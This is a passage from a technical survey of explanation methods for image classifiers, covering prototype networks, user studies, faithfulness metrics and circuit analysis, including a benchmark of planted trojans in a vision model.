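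Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every set of similarities that agrees with it leads to the same class. Their simplest method for finding one adds prototypes in order of similarity until no other class can score higher. In the example, the next prototype is the neck patch, with a similarity of 3, so the three remaining similarities can be at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the crests score 0. That gives 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so two prototypes are sufficient.

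Real networks needed many more prototypes. For a ProtoPNet trained on birds, a sufficient explanation contained 239 prototypes on average, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. The average was 78 for pets, 41 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 25 for cars. Only the average for handwritten digits was below ten, the number of prototypes ProtoPNet has for each class. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the explanations ProtoPNet normally gives are misleading, because they omit matches that could change the prediction.

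Another method uses the distances between prototypes. If a patch is very close to one prototype, it cannot be close to another that is far from the first. This sometimes shortened the explanations for small images, but for wrongly classified birds the method needed all 98,000 pairs of patches and prototypes.

These figures are based on a strict standard, because the simplest method allows for any similarities within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. An explanation with far fewer than 239 prototypes might therefore predict the class correctly for nearly all real birds, but there would be no guarantee, and a user would have to test it on photographs to find out.

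PixPNet shortens the explanation of a class's score by adding up only the similarities of that class's ten prototypes, so ten numbers fully account for the logit. Confirming that this logit is the highest still requires the scores of the other 199 species.

The size of a sufficient explanation depends greatly on the design. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the analysis to newer networks, with these averages for birds:

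| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in a sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

TesNet compares the directions of vectors instead of their distances and encourages prototypes to differ. It was the most accurate and needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet. PIP-Net needed the fewest because most of its weights are zero and no similarity can exceed 1, which limits how much an omitted prototype could add to another class's score. These figures are averages, and the number of prototypes needed varied widely between photographs. PIP-Net's shortest explanations were also longer for other datasets, at 30 prototypes for pets and 103 for flowers. The comparison did not include removing redundant prototypes after training, which would shorten the explanations of all these networks.

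The guarantee applies to similarity scores, not to what the prototypes look like, so a bird classifier whose prototypes come from images of cars could also have short, sufficient explanations.

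## Experiments on what people can do with the explanations

A person may find a prototype network's explanation convincing and still not notice that the network has misidentified the bird. Several research groups have therefore tested explanations by giving people practical tasks, such as spotting wrong predictions or finding a flaw hidden in the network. The results depend heavily on the baseline, because people can often do these tasks fairly well with only the photographs and the network's labels.

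### Right and wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. (Sunnie Kim is not the Been Kim who developed TCAV.) BagNet scores small regions of the image for each class, shows the scores as a heat map for that class, and predicts the class whose map has the highest sum.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a single prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the species' names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds. The last column below covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly:

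| Explanation | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the right species out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but no group judged predictions without explanations, so participants might have been just as trusting without them.

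Despite Grad-CAM's 71.2%, participants using it picked the right species only 26.4% of the time when the network had misclassified the photograph, about as often as by guessing. They identified the network's wrong choice 53.6% of the time. The maps apparently helped people see which species the network favoured, but not whether it was right.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. The tree structure probably did not cause ProtoTree's poor results, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

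Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE asked for fine-grained ratings of a vague quality and hid the similarity scores. They also criticise its rectangular boxes, which can cover much more than the matching area. In their own study, they outlined the matching area and let participants accept one, both or neither of two examples. They tested six prototype networks and ACE on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives.

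Participants judged that 95% of TesNet's prototypes showed a relevant part of the object, compared with 90% of ProtoTree's and 66% of ProtoPNet's. But they considered a prototype and its match similar only 43% of the time for TesNet and 40% for ProtoPNet, the two best results. So the clearer display did not remove the gap between how the networks measure similarity and how people judge it. The results also depend on which question participants are asked, because a prototype can be recognisable as a wing and still match something that does not look like a wing.

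People valued explanations even though they made limited use of them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Predicting the model on new images

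If people understand how a classifier works, they should be able to predict its output for new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to test six attribution methods with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted its output for seven new photographs shown without maps. Maps shown during the test could have given away the label.

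One group saw no maps at all. A control group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a photograph, computed without using the classifier. These are the average accuracies over the three tests:

| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
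| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, and Grad-CAM, occlusion (covering parts of the image) and SmoothGrad helped people significantly. For the leaves, the methods that helped significantly were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. A coarse map is enough to show that a classifier uses the snow in the background, but leaf veins may require finer detail. No method helped with the foxes, where the classifier had misclassified half of the photographs shown.

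Colin and colleagues suspect that the results on foxes reflect a limit of attribution itself. A map can show that the ears mattered, but not whether the classifier was responding to pointed ears or wide ones. They found that the maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. This supports the argument for concepts, but in the later test of CRAFT on foxes, people did worse with its concepts than without any explanation.

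### Biases that nobody mentions

People can predict a husky classifier's output fairly easily once they notice that it relies on snow. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues wanted biases that were harder to see, so they generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks was also related to the class, but the background and the animal's posture were not.

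The researchers trained a network on these pictures and asked 240 people which of the five attributes were relevant to it. They analysed the answers of the 192 who had understood the instructions. One group saw 50 pictures sorted into columns by the network's logit, with no further explanation. Another saw five automatically extracted concepts, each illustrated with highlighted regions.

A third group saw counterfactuals, altered versions of a picture that change the network's output. The network was invertible, meaning that it could also turn its activations back into a picture. If φ(x) is the activation vector for picture x and w contains the weights of the final layer, the altered picture is

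x̃ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

This raises the logit by α(w·w), so participants could watch an animal change as the network became more confident of its class. Guessing would give 50% in each row below:

| Attribute | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
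| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals made the legs and the colour easier to identify, but their overall advantage over the sorted pictures was not significant. Participants who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. A highlighted block could matter because of its colour or its shape, and the highlight doesn't show which. One participant expected only the legs and spine to be highlighted if the legs were relevant, but every image had at least the whole animal highlighted.

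The experiment is weaker evidence against concept extraction in general, because the concepts it used may have been poor ones. Even the five most closely related to the logit had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with it.

The counterfactuals' poor result for the background is also debatable, because it depends on how "relevant" is defined. The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that it mattered. The study counts that answer as wrong because the background had no consistent effect on the class. But changing only the background did shift the logit, in unpredictable directions, by a median of 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the shape of the blocks.

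Adebayo and colleagues gave people a more realistic decision in their study of hidden tags, stripes and blurs. They asked 200 participants to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or no explanation.

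Without explanations, participants gave a flawed model a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. With any of the three explanations, unwarned participants gave it a median of 3. Only warned participants who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV can test a suspicion directly, but only if someone already has one. In separate tests on X-rays, TCAV scores for the ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between a model that relied on a hospital tag and one that did not.

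Even without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the flawed model one point lower than a sound one. Influential training images lowered ratings of both models to 3, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals.

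### Planted flaws

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people to name a model's flaw, rather than judge the whole model as in the dog-breed experiment. They planted 12 trojans, hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label, in a ResNet-50 by retraining it on altered data. With a smiley-face patch added, the network classified 96% of test images as "bullfrog". It classified 31% of images that already contained a fork as "cicada". Other triggers changed the style of the whole picture, for example by giving it the texture of elephant skin.

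Nine tools then synthesised or selected images meant to reveal each trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together.

No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. Feature visualisation with the Fourier method of 2017 was among the worst. Images made for the logit of the affected class helped more than images made for the hidden channels that contributed most to that logit, perhaps because the network detected a trigger through many channels at once. Two tools that synthesise patches designed to fool the network when pasted into other pictures were among the best, as was one that looks for natural images with similar activations to such patches. Combining all nine tools gave the highest score, but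 not by a significant margin. No tool worked for the style triggers.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods, without participants. They gave each method an image containing a trigger patch and compared the map with the patch's position. Most methods did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector. This test favours the methods, since a user who does not know about a trigger may have no image that contains it.

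The researchers say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, because the results could depend on the 12 triggers or the wording of the questions, and because networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The multiple-choice format also helps participants by including the correct answer among the options, which an engineer looking for a real flaw would not have.

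*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that entries to the competition, which was based on the benchmark, set a new record, but that helping people reliably diagnose trojans remained difficult. The competition also included four secret trojans. *TextCAVs* (2024), which took third place, reports that testing the network for concepts described in words was enough to identify all four. A tool that gives online workers limited help may therefore still be useful to someone who can keep asking it new questions.

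### Elimination in the forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues showed people examples that activated a channel strongly and examples that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues point out that a participant can succeed without knowing what the channel responds to. If a weakly activating example and one of the new photographs both show corn, the other photograph is probably the right answer.

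To measure how much this helps, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about what the channel responds to, so participants should have had to guess. But 62 participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50, and 46 participants were right 53.6% of the time for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

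The original scores were 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for the ResNet and 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. However, the ResNet also had less room for improvement above its baseline. As a share of the distance to 100%, the two gains are almost identical:

(83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) ≈ 0.58

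(80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) ≈ 0.57

The control therefore shows that the original difference is unreliable, but not that people understand the transformer better.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. They compared six vision transformers, of which two were supervised models trained on labelled images and four were "foundation models" trained for general use. They call for this kind of comparison in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*. For each model, they extracted features with a sparse autoencoder and selected the three that mattered most to the classification of each of 559 photographs.

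Participants learned about a feature from a MACO image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heat maps showing where it responded. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

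To score a click, the program finds the share p of pixels that have a lower heat-map value than the clicked pixel. It also finds p_μ, the same share for the map's average value:

score = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose p_μ is 0.8, as it might be for a feature that responds to one small spot. A click at p = 0.9 then scores 0.75, and a click at p = 0.4 scores 0.25. A click at a random pixel would score 0.75 − p_μ/2 on average, which is 0.35 in this example, below the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance. This puts features with a small, focused response at a slight disadvantage.

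They scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median click score for each model, multiplied by 100, and the results of the description task:

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
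|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their click score was lowest for this model and they agreed least about what its features meant. A researcher who chose the model whose features seemed easiest to understand would therefore pick one of the least understood in the study.

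All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. But the click score depends on RISE heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with another attribution method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored lowest. There is therefore good evidence that people found DINOv2 and SigLIP harder to understand than ViT-B, but the evidence is less clear for DINOv3 and CLIP.

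The best predictor of how well people understood a model's features was how concentrated each feature's response was. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. The model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict understanding. With only six models, these correlations cannot separate the effect of concentration from that of other differences between the models. Colin and colleagues also found that the models people understood better tended to group objects into broad categories more like people do.

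### Useful explanations and faithful ones

A faithful explanation can fail all of these tests. BagNet predicts the class whose heat map has the highest sum, so its maps show exactly the evidence that decides between the classes. In one version of the four-species task, Kim and colleagues asked which species the network had predicted, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and least blue. They chose correctly 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The maps for the leading species looked too similar to compare by eye. People find it hard to add up many small regions, which a computer does easily, so the result is little evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

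An explanation can also fail in these experiments because of the participants or the way it is displayed. Most of the studies gave people with little or no training a few minutes to learn both the task and the type of explanation. A bird expert or an engineer might do better with the same heat map. The participants in TCAV's 50-person comparison misread attribution maps, possibly for the same reasons.

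Success in these experiments is not conclusive either. Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten strongest prototype matches for an image, each with a similarity score and its class number, and asked which class the network had predicted. Participants were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet. But someone who ignored the pictures and picked the class number that appeared most often near the top of the list could also do well. Online workers from the same group had found most of the matches dissimilar, so high accuracy on this task does not require people to see a resemblance.

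The selection of images also made the task easier. Davoodi and colleagues used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes alone led the network to the same class. This was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. People predicted ProtoPool's class 49% of the time on the selected images, but that figure does not reflect how rarely ten prototypes account for its predictions.

Colin and colleagues tested people on new images without explanations, so participants could not read the answer off the explanation. Better predictions in such a test still do not establish that the explanations are faithful to the classifier. Suppose a program highlights the background of every photograph without ever consulting the classifier. If the classifier recognises wolves by the snow, these maps would teach people the right rule by luck, and their predictions would improve. The same maps would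 mislead people about a classifier that relies on the animal. Improvement across many different classifiers would be better evidence, because it would be harder to explain by luck, but Colin and colleagues used only one classifier for each task.

They also compared each method's usefulness with a common measure of faithfulness, which removes the pixels a map scores highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. Usefulness was weakly related to this measure at best, and some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful to people. The more faithful maps may have been harder to understand, or deleting pixels may be a poor way to measure faithfulness. An experiment with users cannot show which explanation is right.

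## How faithfulness is tested, and why it remains unsettled

To test faithfulness, researchers examine the network instead of its users. They do this in five main ways:

- Sensitivity to the model: they change the network, as in the randomisation tests, and check whether the explanation changes too. If it stays the same, it does not depend on what the network has learned. If it changes, it may still be wrong.
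- Deletion and insertion: they remove or restore the parts of an image that the explanation ranks highest and record the output. A large effect suggests that these parts matter, unless the altered image disturbs the network for some other reason.
- Planted ground truth: they build the data or the model so that they know the right explanation in advance. A method that misses it has failed in that case, but success may not carry over to ordinary networks.
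- Intervention on internal activations: they strengthen, remove or swap a concept inside the network. If the output changes, the concept's direction can affect it, though the direction may not mean what its label suggests.
- Exact accounting: they split the logit into contributions that add up to it. Nothing is missing from the sum, but many different splits have the same sum.

### Deletion and insertion

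A deletion test uses a map to rank the d regions of an image. It removes the regions one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the class score S over the steps:

D = (1/d) Σ_i S(x without its i highest-ranked regions)

Suppose a classifier recognises huskies mainly by the snow. The snow adds 0.5 to its score, the face 0.3, the fur 0.1 and the sky nothing, for a total of 0.9. One map ranks the snow first, and a more plausible map ranks it last:

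| Order of removal | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, face, fur, sky | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Face, fur, sky, snow | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

A faithful map should make the score fall quickly, so the lower average is better, and the test correctly ranks the first map above the second. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a high average is better. Here the averages are 0.775 and 0.5.

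Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce maps that score as well as possible on such curves. This is reasonable for anyone who accepts the curves as a definition of faithfulness, but because the maps are trained for the score, a good score is weak evidence that they are faithful in any other sense. A single ranking of pixels also can't be the best at every step unless the best set of n pixels always lies within the best set of n + 1.

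The main objection to these tests is that a program can't remove a pixel from a photograph without putting something else in its place, and the network has probably never been trained on photographs altered this way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the first network failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

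The replacement colour can also decide which map scores best. Suppose the logit is 2x₁ + 4x₂ and the two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.6. Replacing them one at a time with black (0) lowers the logit by 1.8 and 2.4, which favours a map that ranks the second pixel higher. Replacing them with mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.8 and 0.4, which favours a map that ranks the first pixel higher.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) derive that, for linear models, changing how deleted pixels are replaced can reverse which groups of methods score best on the deletion test. With black as the replacement, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. With added uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. On a ResNet-50, the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods also depended heavily on the replacement.

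The insertion ranking was more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. Maps therefore scored well mostly by making a strange image look normal quickly. Each of the usual replacements that Picard and colleagues tried either left information in the region or made the image unusual. For vision transformers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends excluding patches from the attention step instead of painting over them.

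### Retraining and its critics

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", as a remedy. For each attribution method, they compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in this way, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the replacement removed useful information.

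They repeated this on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

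But ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, and ROAR removes it. The new network can then learn to recognise the dog instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant information has been removed, and they remove different shares of the pixels partly to detect this.

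A map's ROAR score also depends on the shape of the region it marks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased 90% of each bird photograph, choosing the pixels without using any network. A retrained network was still 62% accurate when the erased pixels were scattered, but only 5% accurate when they formed one solid rectangle. They then blurred existing attribution maps, which cannot add information about the network. The blurred maps got better scores in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions.

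This may partly explain the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped grey hole still shows a bird. To avoid this, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tune each network once, with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the training images. They then blank each patch of a test image in turn and check whether the fall in the logit matches the patch's share of the attribution map. The same fine-tuned network can therefore be used to test every attribution method, and fine-tuning hardly changes its accuracy. Because the test removes only one patch at a time, it misses evidence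 that appears twice, such as a pair of ears when either ear is enough to identify the class.

### Known answers and conflicting measures

Artificial images avoid some of these problems. Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in 50 classes. Researchers can cleanly remove a beak or a wing and measure how much that part mattered to the network. The results are reliable for these simple birds, but parts can't be removed as cleanly from real photographs.

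Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested the measures of faithfulness themselves. They computed perfectly faithful explanations of decision trees and scored them with the measures. Even the best measure was 30% away from the value it should give a perfect explanation. They concluded that current measures are too unreliable for real use.

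The measures also disagree. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. Some measures are easy to fool. Poppi and colleagues created Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outscored leading methods on existing measures, according to the 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Fake-CAM gives nearly every pixel the top score, so a test that keeps only the highlighted pixels leaves the photograph almost intact.

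Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in a theoretical study, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, that the measures disagree because they test different claims. Suppose a classifier adds 6 points to its score for "cardinal" if the crest or the beak is visible, and 4 points if the tail is visible. One explanation names the crest and another names the tail. A test that keeps only the named part favours the crest, which scores 6 points to the tail's 4. A test that removes only the named part favours the tail. Removing the tail lowers the score from 10 to 6, but removing the crest leaves it at 10 because the beak is still visible.

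Neither test is wrong, because a heat map does not specify whether the highlighted part is meant to be enough for the prediction or necessary for it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore call faithfulness "incompletely specified" and recommend choosing the measure that fits the explanation's purpose. Their example is the reasons American banks must give for refusing credit.

Their argument explains conflicts like the one between crest and tail well. It is less convincing for ROAR's tendency to score blurred maps higher, since no reasonable purpose requires a map to be blurred. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treats deletion and insertion scores as complementary evidence rather than definitive measures, which is about as much as the scores can support.

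### What each family leaves unexplained

Even a perfect score would not make the explanations complete, because each family covers only part of the path from the pixels to the class:

| Family | What it shows | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Where the important pixels are | What the network recognised there |
| Feature visualisation | An image that strongly activates a unit | Whether photographs activate the unit by the same path |
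| Concept directions | A pattern in a layer's activations | Whether later layers use that pattern |
| Concept bottlenecks | How concept scores lead to a class | How the backbone produced the scores |
| Prototypes | How similarities lead to a class | What makes two patches similar to the backbone |

A concept can be present in a classifier but have little effect on its output. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) extracted 16 concepts from one layer of a deepfake detector, which classifies images of faces as real or fake. Four had almost no effect on the logits, including one that mostly matched hair and one that mostly matched the background.

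Vanian and colleagues then replaced the concept values of one image with those of another and let the network finish its computation. The resulting label matched the second image's label in 87% of cases. This is evidence that the 16 directions together carry much of the information the detector uses. However, with only two labels, many pairs of images would have matched without the swap. About 25 dimensions also account for over 90% of the variation in that layer, so swapping 16 directions may replace much of what the layer encodes.

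An intervention can also change a network's output as expected when the concepts are not the ones the network uses. In an essay, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a layer that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, while later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn one entry per object, because each image then needs one active entry instead of two. The entries are easy to name, and removing "red square" would change the output, even though no step in the network deals with red squares as such. Apollo Research concludes that researchers cannot tell which features a network computes with from activations alone, and also need information from its weights or its other layers.

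### Faithful by construction

Supporters of concept bottlenecks and prototype networks can reply that these models compute the class from the scores they display, so the explanation is exact from that layer onward. The same is true of the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, where a list of the 2,048 terms in the weighted sum is faithful but almost useless. A bottleneck or prototype layer improves on that list by attaching a name or a picture to each term, but the final sum does not guarantee that the name or picture is right.

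Two backbones can both give a photograph a score of 0.9 for "yellow belly" when one responds to the belly and the other to the branch under the bird. If their final layers are the same, so are their predictions and explanations, although the networks recognise the bird differently. Leakage and misleading prototype matches are failures of this kind. The claim that such models are faithful by construction therefore holds for the final calculation, but not for the statement a user reads, that the bird's belly mattered. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) likewise object that the feature extractor in these models remains uninterpretable.

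A classifier's design can still make its explanations much more faithful if it also restricts how information flows from the pixels. In Hesse and colleagues' test, two classifiers designed to produce accurate maps did significantly better than standard networks. One was BagNet, which scores small regions separately. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that keeps the parts of an object isolated from one another and outputs a score for how much each part contributed. On 200 test images, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured effect of removing each part, compared with at most 0.34 for competing methods.

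### Circuits read from the weights

Researchers who study circuits try to explain the backbone itself. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examine units that respond to something recognisable and the weights that connect them. One GoogLeNet unit that detects cars has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field and from wheel detectors in the lower part. These weights show both what the unit responds to and how the network combines the parts.

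The most thorough example is *Curve Detectors* (2020), in which Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of units that each detect curves at a different angle. They tested the units with synthesised images, artificial curves and hundreds of photographs from across the range of activations, not just the strongest. When they rotated a curve, one detector's response faded as the next one's rose. They found the reason in the weights, which give each detector positive input from earlier line and curve detectors that fit along its curve, and negative input from those at conflicting angles.

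For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group used this description to build curve detectors, setting every weight by hand instead of training them. The artificial units responded much like the learned ones. This is a demanding test, because a description that left out an important step would probably not have produced a working detector. The test also covers the whole path from the pixels to the unit, which the other families leave partly unexplained.

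However, the scope of this work is very narrow. Curve detection involves more than 50,000 weights, and the result explains one early family of units in one network, not how the network classifies an image. Later layers are harder to explain because a feature can be spread over several units. *Zoom In* reports that the layer after the car detector spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, so reading one unit at a time no longer works.

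### FaCT

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues change the network so that a program can do the tracing. Their model, FaCT, uses B-cos layers, which replace the usual unit with

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

where w has length 1 and there is no bias. The cosine is close to 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights, so the unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble them. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Ordinary weights of (0.6, 0) would give the same result for this input. For any one image, each layer therefore amounts to a table of weights, and multiplying the tables of successive layers gives one exact weight for every input value.

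FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder without biases into such a network and passes only the reconstructed activations to the later layers. No information can bypass the concepts at that point. The logit of each class is then an exact sum:

logit = Σ_k (contribution of concept k)

The same multiplication traces each concept back to the pixels, so the user does not need a separate attribution method or an enlarged grid. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow accounted for 4.3% of the logit. In a basketball photograph misclassified as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, which helps explain the confusion.

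Adding the autoencoder reduces accuracy and speed only slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3%, and classifying 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds instead of 104. However, the method requires a B-cos network, so it cannot explain an existing ordinary one. The dictionaries are also large, with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by removing concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster with FaCT's ranking than with rankings by gradient or Sobol index. The comparison with Sobol indices is somewhat unfair, because computing them for so many concepts takes so much computation that the researchers had to use a rough estimate. In early layers, much of the loss of accuracy came from removing a few concepts that are active in every image and probably represent an average. FaCT's ranking was still the best when the researchers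 left these concepts in.

Contributions that add up exactly to a model's output may still not predict how the output changes when an input changes. In the example with x = (3, 4), the second input has a weight of 0, so it contributes nothing to the output of 1.8. But setting that input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second input was reducing the output, which the sum does not show because the weights themselves depend on the image.

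As with other sparse autoencoders, the choice of concepts is not unique. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different sparsity settings had a stability of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Apollo Research's objection about colour and shape still applies. Exactness also does not make a concept understandable. In one study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as easier to interpret than the channels of a B-cos network, but still gave some concepts low ratings.

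### Claims that an experiment can refute

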